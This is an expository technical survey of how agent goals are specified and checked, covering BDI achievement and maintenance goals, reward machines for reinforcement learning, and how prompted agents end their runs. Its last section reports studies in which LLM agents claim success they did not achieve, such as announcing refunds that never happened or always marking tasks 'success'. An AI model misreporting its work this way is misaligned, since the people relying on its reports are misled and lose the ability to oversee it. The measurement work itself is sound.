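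In their scheme, dropping a goal just removes it, whereas aborting it first runs clean-up code that the programmer has attached to the plan. For a refund, that code could cancel a transfer still in progress. When an achievement goal leaves suspension, the agent checks s and f before looking for a plan, since either may have become true in the meantime.

The agent also repeats this check whenever a plan for an achievement goal finishes, whereas a perform goal ends with its plan. An agent with three identical perform goals therefore normally runs the plan three times, while three identical achievement goals may need one to three runs. If a clerk submits the same refund twice by mistake, an agent with a perform goal pays it twice. With an achievement goal, the second request succeeds without any action if the agent already believes that the first refund has arrived.

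Thangarajah and colleagues also let the agent drop a goal when it finds no plan for it, which they describe as the most common behaviour in BDI systems. The goal can then end in a way that neither s nor f covers. A clerk would want the log to record this ending separately, because "no plan found" does not mean the refund is impossible.

### What the test depends on

Goal(s, P, f) is defined over states of the world, but the interpreter has access only to the agent's beliefs. To link the two, Winikoff and colleagues assume that a condition is true in the world exactly when it follows from the agent's beliefs. Their example is written so that this assumption holds. In the published program, the human's moving of the chair is a step in the cat's own jumping plan, which updates the cat's beliefs at the same moment. The plan also writes the cat's new location into the belief store after each jump.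 The basic rules assume that actions always succeed, although Winikoff and colleagues note that a success check would be easy to add.

Testing s is useful only if the belief that makes it true comes from a source other than the plan, such as the bank's report. If the transfer plan itself adds that belief, by ending with the line `+refunded`, then s is true whenever the plan finishes, and the agent again treats a finished plan as an achieved goal. Sardina and Padgham point out that in CAN only plans could change beliefs, while CANPLAN2 also accepts input from sensors. Hübner and colleagues likewise expect their robot to learn its position by perceiving its surroundings.

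Observation reduces the mismatch between an agent's beliefs and the world but does not eliminate it. The cleaning robot of Braubach and colleagues may remember a piece of waste that the wind has since blown away. It sets off for the old position and drops the goal only when it can see that the place is empty. Until then, the robot checks the goal condition correctly but gets the wrong answer because its belief is out of date.

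The programmer also had to write s and f in the vocabulary of the belief store. A CAN condition consists of stored facts joined by "and", "or", "not" and "there is". The code that adds `refunded` determines what it means, and if the shop gives a customer a voucher, no rule of the language determines whether that counts as a refund. Braubach and colleagues note that goals in natural language rely on a huge amount of implicit context and background knowledge, whereas the meaning of an executable goal has to be defined exactly.

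A condition of this kind is also either true or false. If the agent has repaid the price of the goods but not the postage, `refunded` is still false, and running P again might repay the goods a second time. The programmer can split the goal in two, with a test for each part. But two separate goals are not always equivalent to one joint goal, as the rules of GOAL show, because the agent may achieve them at different times. A meeting, for example, needs a free room and available participants at the same time. Hübner and colleagues left such joint goals to future work.

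The choice of f is probably the hardest part, because an agent with an f that never becomes true may retry forever. In the cat program, the goal of reaching food sits below the goal of not being hungry. The higher goal's failure condition is `fail`, which seems never to hold. If there is no food, the lower goal fails, the higher goal starts again, and the lower goal fails again. An f that becomes true too easily is just as bad. The published list of the cat's starting beliefs leaves out the food on the table. If the program treats every fact missing from the store as false, as many do, nofood is true from the start and the cat gives up before it looks around.

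Hübner and colleagues warn of such loops and advise programmers to write context conditions that make a plan applicable only when it has a chance of succeeding. Sardina and Padgham concede that a CANPLAN2 agent may still overcommit to a goal if it always has a plan it can carry out but none that works. This would happen to the refund agent if the customer had closed the account and the bank returned each transfer without giving a reason. The transfer plan would always be applicable, nothing would add `unpayable` to the store, and the agent would send the money again after every return.

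## How classical agents kept a condition true

A goal Goal(s, P, f) keeps the agent working until s or f becomes true. With a maintenance goal, the agent may have nothing to do for hours because the condition already holds, and then have to act at once. The programmer therefore has to supply a condition to monitor, a trigger for acting, a goal that restores or protects the condition, and a rule for when to stop maintaining it.

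*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) describes a maintenance goal for a simulated Mars rover that needs enough charge to return to its base. The monitored condition is a battery level of at least 30 percent. If the level drops below that, the rover adopts an achievement goal called PauseAndRecharge and stands still until its solar cells have charged the battery. If it only predicts a drop, it can instead adopt ConserveEnergy and drive more slowly or postpone some of its scientific work. The maintenance goal ends once the rover has explored a certain rock and a canyon.

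That last rule does not quite fit its purpose. The rover needs the charge to get home, but the rule stops requiring it at the last target, even if the rover is still away from base. A programmer would do better to add "and is back at base" to the stopping condition.

The rover also uses the ending rule to estimate how much of the obligation remains. With the rock explored, the maintenance goal is 50 percent complete. If the rover then finds four targets in the canyon, one of the rule's five parts is done, so completion falls to 20 percent. (The paper states that the goal's *relevance* falls to 20 percent, but by its own definition relevance rises to 80 percent.) A rover that has already had to recharge once and still has much of its work ahead may decide to drive more slowly.

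### Repairing a violation and preventing one

Reactive maintenance waits until the condition fails and then repairs it. Proactive maintenance acts on a prediction that the condition will fail. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) proposed a method for each in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*. In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared both with their own method in the same Mars rover scenario. The rover moves on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with a charging depot in the centre. Each move uses one unit of charge, and in the 2023 experiments the battery holds 40.

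The reactive rover must keep more than 20 units of charge. No cell is more than 20 moves from the depot, so a rover that turns back at 20 always reaches it. The proactive rover only needs more charge than the number of moves from its current cell to the depot.

Suppose the rover has to visit place A, 10 moves from the depot, and then place B, 11 moves from A and 9 from the depot.

| Leg | Reactive rover | Proactive rover |
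|---|---|---|
| Depot to A | 10 | 10 |
| A towards B | 10, then turns back one move short | 11, reaches B |
| Back to the depot | 8 | 9 |
| Depot to B and back, after recharging | 18 | not needed |
| Total charge used | 46 | 30 |

The reactive rover could use the lower threshold too, but it would have no spare charge. Suppose a third place, C, is 14 moves from B and 11 from the depot. The reactive rover leaves B with 19 units, too few to reach C and get home. On the way, it turns round when its charge equals the number of moves back to the depot, so it arrives with an empty battery. If any move back used more than one unit, it would not arrive. A proactive rover works out at B that the trip to C and home takes 25 units, and it recharges first. Wu and colleagues say that a condition typically has to be more "conservative" when the agent cannot reliably predict its violation.

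### Checking a plan before adopting its goal

In the proactive method of Duff and colleagues, the agent checks before it pursues an achievement goal whether the plans for that goal might conflict with a maintenance goal. It does this using summaries of the plans' resource use and effects. *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes the underlying structure, a tree in which each goal has its possible plans below it and each plan has its subgoals below that. Every node summarises the resources and effects of the nodes beneath it. If a goal has one plan that uses 10 units and another that uses 14, its summary gives a range of 10 to 14. The agent can compare this range with the battery's remaining charge without working through every step.

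If the check finds a conflict, the agent can carry out a preventive plan first, such as recharging, or decline to adopt the goal.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this saves. They gave the rover between 1 and 15 randomly placed destinations and averaged the results over 100 runs. Every agent reached all its destinations, so they compared the agents' battery use. Duff and colleagues' reactive agent used the most, and their proactive agent used less.

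Wu and colleagues' own scheduler did better than both, especially with many destinations. It builds a tree of possible next actions from any of the agent's current plans and simulates random continuations before choosing one. They built it because the 2006 method assumes that preventive measures do not interact with the agent's other plans. A trip to the depot may pass close to a destination, and their scheduler can combine the trip with a visit there. Even its reactive version may continue with another goal after a violation, so the rover one move short of B could make that move before turning back.

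These results probably overstate the benefit of prediction, since every move in the scenario uses exactly one battery unit and the forecast is never wrong. The comparison also measures only battery units, not the computation a real rover would need to run the scheduler's 1,000 simulations in each decision cycle (100 rounds of 10).

### Looking ahead during execution

A check before adoption can miss problems that develop later. Koen Hindriks and Birna van Riemsdijk make this objection to Duff and colleagues in *Satisfying Maintenance Goals*, a chapter of *Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies V* (Baldoni, Son and colleagues, 2008). Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's agent looks ahead each time it chooses an action. Tech Briefs describes a lunar rover system based on a similar idea. It re-verifies the whole plan as astronauts use up energy, so they learn of a shortage while they still have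 options.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a truck, programmed in GOAL, that has to carry two parcels from a to b through ab1 and ab2. It starts with two units of fuel and uses one on each stretch. The only filling station is at ab1, where the truck arrives with one unit left and can fill up to three. The original program permits both driving on and filling up there, and may pick either. If the truck drives on, it reaches ab2 with an empty tank. Adding the maintenance goal "fuel is above zero" rules out driving on, so the truck has to fill up. The goal only restricts the agent's choice of actions, but here that is enough to make it take a preventive step.

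Formally, a run is a sequence of the agent's states. With a lookahead of n, the first k states of a run are safe if the first k + n − 1 states all satisfy every maintenance goal. With n = 1 this covers only the k states, and with n = 2 it also covers the next one. The lookahead operator cuts off each possible run at the end of its longest safe beginning. In practice, the agent keeps going until every available action would lead to a violation within n steps, then stops.

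With infinite lookahead, the agent follows only runs that never violate a maintenance goal, but no program can look infinitely far ahead. A shorter lookahead permits more runs, including some that lead to dead ends. A lookahead of one is enough in the truck example, where the truck starts with two units of fuel, but it would not be enough if the truck started with three. The truck would then reach ab1 with two units and could drive on to ab2 with one. It would have to stop there for good, because the last stretch would empty the tank. A lookahead of two would have made it fill up at ab1.

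Hindriks and van Riemsdijk prove that a lookahead of one is always enough for an agent to keep going if it can undo every action and has at least one safe action at the start. It can then back out of any dead end. However, it may go back and forth forever without getting anything done. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that take actions they can't undo, such as sending a letter.

### When the two goals conflict

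Suppose the truck must keep its load below a weight of 4, and the two parcels weigh 3 and 2. The program does not let the truck set off until it has loaded both. With a lookahead of two, the agent does nothing, because after loading either parcel it would have to load the other and break the limit. With a lookahead of one, it loads one parcel and then stops.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk discuss three ways to handle a conflict between an achievement goal, such as delivering two parcels, and a maintenance goal, such as not overloading the truck. The agent can keep both goals unchanged and do nothing, which is reasonable if the truck will not start when overloaded and one parcel is worthless without the other. It can violate the maintenance goal for as short a time as possible, which is reasonable if a brief overload does little harm. Or it can weaken the achievement goal and deliver only one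 parcel.

They adopt the third policy. Their algorithm follows each available action n steps ahead and looks for at least one continuation without a violation. If no action has one, the algorithm picks the action with the fewest conflicts, finds the achievement goal that led to it, and drops part of that goal. It then takes no action for one step and recomputes its options.

Other researchers keep the achievement goal intact but change when the agent pursues it. Duff and colleagues propose that the agent can decline the goal at the outset. Harland and colleagues suggest that it can also suspend or abort the goal once it predicts a violation of the condition. They add that if several goals together would break the condition, the agent may find a subset that would not.

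The choice matters a lot to a shop. Suppose the refund agent must keep an account balance above 100, the account holds 150, and a customer is owed 80. The agent can make the customer wait, pay the 80 and top up the account afterwards, or pay something under 50 now. Nothing in the logic makes one option better than the others, so whoever writes the program has to decide which goal takes priority. A customer with a legal right to the full amount would not accept the policy that works for the parcels.

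### Filtering actions and monitoring the world

The clerk's ban on writing to the customer is much easier to keep than the balance, although both are maintenance goals, because the agent can break the ban only by acting. An action filter, a few lines of code that run before the "send" action, can block it unless the belief store records that finance has approved. The filter needs no forecast beyond the action's own effect, and if the agent is in doubt, doing nothing is always safe. A harness could apply the same check to a prompted agent's tool calls.

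Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's agents cannot drop a maintenance goal, so their framework has no rule for ending one. A programmer can still express the ban on sending a letter before finance approves by writing the condition as "no letter has gone out, or finance has approved". Only a letter sent before approval makes this condition false.

Filtering the agent's own payments can't guarantee that the balance stays at 100 or more, because the bank takes fees, customers reverse payments, and a colleague uses the same account. The lookahead semantics leaves out such changes, since only the agent's actions lead from one state to the next. Under that semantics, an agent that stops acting still satisfies its maintenance goals, but a real balance can fall below 100 while the agent does nothing.

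To protect the balance, the agent has to read the account regularly, predict what will leave it, have a way to add money, and allow for the time a top-up takes. If up to 40 a day can leave the account and a top-up takes two days to arrive, the agent must order the top-up before the balance falls to 180. Even then, one unexpected withdrawal of 90 can break the condition, so the programmer can guarantee only that the agent will notice and respond.

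The filter fails if the agent wrongly believes that finance has approved, and it covers only listed actions. If the payment service emails every customer a receipt, the agent emails the customer by making the refund, and a filter on "send" does not block it. If the clerk meant that *nobody* in the shop should write, filtering one agent's actions is not enough, because the ban again depends on other people.

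### What prediction requires

Each method that prevents violations needs a model of what actions do. In the truck program, the programmer lists the facts that must hold before each action and the facts the action changes. *Maintenance of social commitments in multiagent systems* likewise leaves the lookahead mechanism to the agent's designer and keeps it separate from the maintenance goal, so the goal can be correct while the forecast is wrong. If soft sand doubles the energy a move uses, a rover that planned on one unit per cell will accept a trip it cannot finish.

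Longer forecasts also take more computation. An agent that always has five actions to choose from faces five possible sequences with a lookahead of one, and nearly ten million with a lookahead of ten. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk make the lookahead adjustable for this reason, and say the programmer should use knowledge of the domain to work out the minimum needed. Summaries avoid this search, but Patricia Shaw and Rafael Bordini warn in the same volume that the summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans.

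Lookahead protects only the conditions that the programmer has written down. The Mars rover of Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith needs free memory to run its recharging process. With a maintenance goal for the battery alone, the rover would start recharging at the right moment, but recharging could still fail because another task had filled the memory. They propose either pausing all other goals before recharging or adding a second maintenance goal for the memory. The programmer can add that second goal only after noticing that the battery goal depends on free memory.

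## Temporal logic and reward machines as task specifications for learning agents

The truck and the rovers relied on a programmer's description of what each action does. An agent that learns by reinforcement starts without one. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. A programmer still has to write the code that computes the reward, and that code now has to contain the goal condition.

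Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state.

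This causes trouble with rules about order. Suppose the shop tightens the clerk's instruction so that the agent must get approval from finance, then refund the order, and only then write to the customer. The shop trains the agent in a simulation whose state is a page with the buttons "ask finance", "refund" and "write", and the page looks the same after every click. A click on "write" is then the same transition whether or not the refund has gone out, so the reward function must give it the same reward in both cases. If that reward is 1, the agent learns to write at once, and if it is 0, the agent gets no reward for finishing the job.

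An ordinary reward function would be enough if the page showed the approval and the refund, because the state would then contain the relevant history. Otherwise the designer has to add a memory, such as a finite automaton, which is a small set of states with rules for moving between them.

### From a formula to an automaton

Temporal logic can state the required order, with U for "until" and ◇ for "eventually" as before:

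(¬refund U approval) ∧ (¬message U refund) ∧ ◇message

A temporal logic formula can require that no refund is issued until there is an approval, that no message is sent until there is a refund, and that a message is eventually sent. Agents train in separate, finite attempts called episodes, so researchers often interpret such formulas over finite runs, where a formula is either true or false once the run is over.

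One way to build the automaton is to work out, at each step of a run, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For φ U ψ, nothing remains if ψ holds now. If only φ holds, the whole formula remains, and if neither holds, the formula has failed. For ◇ψ, nothing remains if ψ holds now, and otherwise ◇ψ remains.

If at most one event happens per step, an approval at the start removes the clause about approval and leaves (¬message U refund) ∧ ◇message. A refund then leaves ◇message, and a message after that leaves "true". A refund before the approval, or a message before the refund, makes the formula permanently false. Every other event leaves the remaining formula unchanged. Only five remaining formulas are possible (the original, the two shorter ones, "true" and "false"), so the automaton needs five states, and its transitions are the events that turn one formula into another.

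When the formulas are interpreted over finite runs, a run that ends with ◇message unsatisfied has failed, since no message can follow, and a run that ends without violating □¬message has succeeded. The three-valued monitors of Bauer and colleagues would return an inconclusive verdict for both. The finite interpretation gives a definite verdict, but that verdict depends on when the episode ends, which the designer must also decide.

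### The definition of a reward machine

An automaton of this kind only accepts or rejects a run. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) attached rewards to such an automaton and called the result a *reward machine*. They observed that a programmer writes the reward function and then hides it from the learner, which can only query it for reward values. A learner that can see the function's structure might need less experience.

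Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later gave a cleaner definition. The designer chooses a set P of propositions, which stand for events the agent can detect. The machine then has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the initial state
- F, a set of terminal states, which may be empty if the task never ends
- δᵤ, which takes the current state and the set of events that have just occurred and returns the next state
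- δᵣ, which gives the reward

In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ returns a number that depends on the machine's state and the events. In the general version, each state returns a reward function, so the designer can also penalize a robot slightly for the force it applies to its joints.

The machine receives events from a separate *labelling function* L, not raw data from the environment. L takes each step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of events that occurred in it. For the refund agent, L would be the code that turns a reply from finance into "approval" and a bank record into "refund".

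Later papers vary the details. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), for example, uses a single accepting state for success. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines can specify everything that regular expressions and temporal logic over finite runs can.

Here is the refund task as a simple reward machine. Each cell gives the next state and the reward.

| State | Approval | Refund | Message | No event |
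|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, awaiting approval | u₁, 0 | violated, 0 | violated, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁, refund due | u₁, 0 | u₂, 0 | violated, 0 | u₁, 0 |
| u₂, message due | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | done, 1 | u₂, 0 |

"Done" and "violated" are terminal states. If several events could happen in one step, the table would need a column for each of the eight possible sets of events.

In a good run, the agent looks up the parcel (no event, so the machine stays in u₀), asks finance and gets the approval (u₁), pays the refund (u₂) and writes to the customer. The machine moves to "done" and the agent receives 1. In a bad run, the agent gets the approval but writes to the customer before paying the refund. The message takes the machine from u₁ to "violated", and the episode ends with a total reward of 0. The clerk's original ban would have allowed that message, because finance had already approved.

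The table also makes gaps in the formula easy to see. A second refund in u₂ changes nothing, so the shop can pay twice and still reach "done". The programmer can forbid this by changing one cell. The violation reward may also need changing, because an agent that breaks the rule earns the same as one that does nothing. Some later work gives −1 for an unrecoverable failure.

The reward machine assigns a reward after the message has gone out, whereas an action filter would block a violating message before it is sent. The agent therefore learns to avoid violations partly by committing them, which is acceptable in a simulation but hardly with real customers.

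### Learning from steps the agent did not take

The agent chooses its action from the pair (s, u), the environment's state and the machine's state. Over such pairs the reward is Markovian again, so any standard learning algorithm applies. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward it can expect after action a. After each step it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

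where the maximum is over the next actions a′. At the end of an episode, the target is just r.

Toro Icarte and colleagues noticed that this update doesn't use all the information in each step, because the machine can also compute what the same step would have earned from any of its other states. Their method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), therefore updates the estimate for every machine state after every action.

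This example uses the page with three buttons and assumes that finance approves whenever the agent asks. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each new value replaces the old one.

| Episode | First click | What happens in u₀ | Useful update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write | violation, reward 0 | "write" in u₂ is worth 1 |
| 2 | refund | violation, reward 0 | "refund" in u₁ is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
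| 3 | ask finance | machine moves to u₁ | "ask finance" in u₀ is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

After two violations and one correct click, the agent can complete the whole task by following its estimates, although it has never done so before. Without the extra updates, it would have to complete the sequence by chance before it received any reward, and it would then need more episodes for the value to spread back to the first click.

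The shortcut assumes that the environment responds the same way regardless of the machine's state. If the payment service blocks refunds without an approval, the click in episode 2 produces no refund, and the agent learns nothing about u₁ from it. The approval is then part of the environment's state, and the designer should include it there.

CRM converges to an optimal policy in the limit if it keeps its estimates in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the table.

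The machine can also supply small rewards for progress. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the value of each machine state and add a bonus based on the differences between these values, using a known formula that leaves the best policy unchanged. In one task, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decoration. The adjusted reward for breaking a decoration is 0.9 or 1.0, because the formula has to treat all terminal states alike. Delivering the coffee still earns a higher reward, but a positive reward in the log does not necessarily mean that the robot behaved well.

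### The original experiments

In their 2018 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM, an earlier form of CRM that keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. They compared it with plain Q-learning and with hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for each subgoal and then choose among them. In the office grid, with four tasks and 30 runs, QRM soon solved every task optimally. The hierarchical methods settled on worse solutions, and plain Q-learning had not found an optimal one by the end of training. QRM also did best on ten crafting tasks across ten random maps of a Minecraft-like grid. A version with neural networks outperformed the alternatives on ten tasks in a "water world", where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

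The hierarchical methods fall short because each skill is optimized only to reach its own subgoal quickly. For example, a robot that goes to the nearest coffee machine may end up further from the office.

The same weakness appeared in later experiments with a simulated six-jointed running robot. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as possible. By the end of training, CRM completed 9 laps on average and a hierarchical method about 6. The CRM robot had learned to slow down before each turn, while the other ran at full speed to the point and overshot. The hierarchical method did better on a task that required running straight through a chain of five points. It finished in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 in some runs. Toro Icarte and colleagues had designed this task to be hard for CRM, since practice at one stage earns no reward at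 the others.

CRM also needs more computation, because it makes one update per machine state at every step. Even the plain Q-learning agents in these comparisons received the machine's state as an input, and every label was correct. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of reusing experience across the machine's states, but provide little evidence about the value of having a machine or the effect of wrong labels.

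### Wrong labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a good sensor can be misleading. In its office grid, two of the 108 cells have coffee. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none. If the robot visited every cell once, the sensor would fire correctly about twice and wrongly about once, so the probability of coffee when it fires is only about 65 percent.

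If the sensor fires when the agent has no coffee, an agent that trusts it moves its reward machine to "has coffee" and walks to the office with nothing to deliver. Parac and colleagues instead have the agent keep a probability for each machine state. After the sensor fires, the agent assigns about 65 percent to "has coffee" and 35 percent to "no coffee yet", and its policy receives these probabilities as input.

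Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine itself. It samples several plausible event sequences from each noisy record. A logic-learning program then looks for a compact machine that explains most of them, giving more weight to those more likely to be correct. When the machine's predictions about how episodes end become too inaccurate, the program learns a new machine.

The experiments used three levels of "sensor confidence", the probability that an event has really happened when the sensor reports it: 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the coffee example, even a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right about 99.5 percent of the time. Prob-IRM solved the task of fetching coffee at all three levels, and did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten reward machine. An earlier method that learns reward machines but treats every label as correct worked with perfect sensors and did much worse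 with noisy ones. A neural network with its own memory and no reward machine never solved the office tasks reliably, even with perfect sensors, which is some evidence that explicit states are useful.

Longer tasks are harder to learn, however. At a confidence of 0.8, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because error-free examples become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

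With several noisy sensors, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one, which shows that a specification that is correct for perfect labels is not always the best one to train with. The handwritten machine had a direct route from the start to success for when the coffee and office sensors fire together. False alarms kept adding a little probability to that route until the episode ended too early. In the learned machine, this probability built up more slowly.

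Prob-IRM depends on one noise-free signal, which indicates whether the episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable if a supervisor, such as a human, can judge completion accurately, but that judgement is the hard part in the refund agent's case.

The method also treats sensor errors as random, with known rates. But a labelling function that counts the bank's "accepted" as a refund makes the same mistake every time. The machine moves to u₂, the agent tells the customer that the money has arrived, and the reward is 1. The agent's numbers for the machine's states would not reveal the error, because the programmer built it into the meaning of the label.

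### Counting, and goals without a deadline

A finite machine cannot count without limit. It can express "Send at most three reminders" with one state for each number of reminders sent so far, but it cannot express "Send exactly as many letters as there were refunds" if the number of refunds has no upper bound, because that would take infinitely many states. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that such rules require an external memory, and *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machines.

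Goals with no deadline pose a different difficulty for temporal logic. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a finite number of interactions only for formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps.

Their argument carries over to an open order and two payment services. On each attempt, one service refunds the customer with probability p, the other gets the account blocked with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which service is which. For the goal "eventually refunded", using the right service forever succeeds with probability 1, and using the wrong one always fails. Until the agent has seen a payment or a block, it can only guess. The chance of seeing either in N attempts is at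 most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 0.1 percent. More attempts help with this p, but for any fixed number of attempts, a small enough p almost always leaves the agent guessing. The goal "never blocked" has the same problem.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has only fourteen attempts, even the right service succeeds with probability at most 14p, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success when p is tiny. When p is large, the agent soon finds out which service works.

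The theorem concerns guarantees for every possible environment, so it does not mean that learning usually fails. A designer who knows that p is at least one in a hundred can work out how many attempts are enough. Yang and colleagues list this kind of assumption among the ways around the result, along with formulas with a fixed horizon and objectives that only resemble temporal logic.

Reward machines usually use discounted reward, which avoids the problem because distant rewards add almost nothing to the total. But discounting can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a quick route completes the refund task in one step with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks the rule, while a slow route always completes it on the fifth step. With a reward of 1 for completion and γ = 0.9, the quick route is worth 0.7 and the slow route 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the agent takes the quick route and breaks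 the rule 30 percent of the time. An agent that maximised the probability of satisfying the formula would take the slow route. Adding a reward of −1 for a violation lowers the quick route's value to 0.4 and reverses the choice. The formula doesn't specify the discount factor or the rewards, so the designer has to choose them.

### Machines written by language models

Writing a reward machine by hand requires an expert, and several groups now have a language model do it. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a model receives a task description and an image of the environment and produces a machine that rewards subgoals such as collecting a key or opening a door. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, point out that this system takes its labelling function from the environment's source code, which is rarely available outside a simulation. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns the labelling function from recorded runs,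 but people must label these runs first.

RM-VLM uses a language model to generate propositions and a reward machine for each task from the task descriptions. It then uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to determine which propositions hold in pictures of the environment. Parac and Ardon tested this on twelve tasks in a grid world, a robot workspace and a 3D room.

The language model wrote each machine ten times. In 114 of 120 attempts, its machine accepted and rejected the same runs as an expert's, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 were correct. However, the commands were clear, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle," and contained nothing as ambiguous as the clerk's "refund". Parac and Ardon also trained their agents on the experts' machines, so the agents' success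 rates do not measure the whole process of turning a sentence into a trained agent.

The next table gives success rates on some of the tasks for three sources of reward. In the first column of figures, the vision-language model judges from images whether the agent has completed the whole task. In the other two, a reward machine tracks progress through the task, using either the model's labels or the true ones.

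| Task | Model judges the whole task | Machine, model's labels | Machine, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put a cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

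The reward machine helps a great deal because it keeps track of what came before, so the model only has to identify what is visible in each image. The drop from 0.97 to 0.53 comes from errors in the labels. That task was the only robot one that required the model to recognise a *closed* drawer and window, which it did less reliably than anything else. On the last task, even perfect labels gave only 0.58, so most of the failures must come from difficulty in learning to act, which a better goal condition would not have prevented.

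Parac and Ardon also keep a probability for each machine state, and they add knowledge about the environment. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, the label "drawer open" should not count while the drawer is locked. On the task of opening the drawer and window, this raised the success rate to 0.98, from 0.59 when the agent trusted the labels. The method needs the vision model's error rate for each proposition, which Parac and Ardon estimated from a small set of runs with correct labels. Somebody still has to supply those labels, even though the language model can write the machine.

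## How prompted agents decide that they are finished

A reward machine has a final state, and ordinary code moves the machine into it when the right labels arrive. A prompted agent in practical use rarely has anything comparable. Its run ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, calls a tool that means "finished", or uses up a budget. Code can detect each of these events without checking anything outside the run, such as the order, the bank or the customer.

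### How a run ends

Codex, Claude Code and Copilot end a turn at the final message, but other harnesses give the model a tool for finishing. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests robot-control agents that end an attempt by calling `done` with a short report and a true-or-false claim of success. The coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) call `task_complete`, and can set its `verified` field to false if something kept them from checking their work. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents, the agent enters "success" or "fail" in a status field.

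A program can read a status field more easily than a sentence, but the model still chooses the field's value. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted the entries of four agent designs in AppWorld. Two wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", whether or not they had done the task. For these two, the field records only that the agent has finished, much like a classical plan whose last line adds the belief "refunded".

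A budget doesn't test the result either, since 80 steps can run out just before the refund or long after it.

The researchers who study these endings do have a goal condition. After each run, a program checks the state of a simulated world against what the task required. The agent never sees the result, so the researchers can compare what it claimed with what happened.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | State of order 4417 | What the agent does |
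|---|---|---|
| Done and reported | The money has arrived | Reports the refund |
| Done but not recognised | The money has arrived | Reports failure, or keeps working |
| Not done but claimed (false success) | The money has not arrived | Reports the refund |
| Not done and admitted | The money has not arrived | Says that it could not make the refund |

A false success is usually worse for the shop than an admitted failure, because the clerk closes the case and nobody looks again until the customer complains. An agent that doesn't recognise a completed refund wastes effort and may pay it twice. Runs in which the budget ends before the agent has claimed anything need a separate count, since nobody knows what the agent would have reported.

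### False success in customer service

Advani measured false success in tau2-bench, where a language model plays a customer and the agent has to change a booking, arrange a refund or fix a phone problem. The data are 9,876 public runs from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of the runs ended in the wrong state.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
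|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

(The paper gives slightly different ranges elsewhere, up to 52 percent for airline and retail.)

Advani sorted the failed runs by checking the agent's last message against two lists of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "refund of $50" counted as a claim of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human agent" as an admission of failure. Advani classed messages with phrases from both lists or neither as ambiguous, and these made up a fifth of all failures. A human check of 200 runs from the two clear classes agreed with the label in 91.5 percent of cases.

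These rules give two rather different errors the same label. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that the database has no record of. But a run also fails if the agent misreads the request, refunds the wrong item, and then truthfully describes what it did. Its last message would contain the same phrases.

The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer there can check the state of the system independently, so an agent that announces a repair may hear that the phone still doesn't work. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, contains only 15 false successes, and differs from the other domains in many ways.

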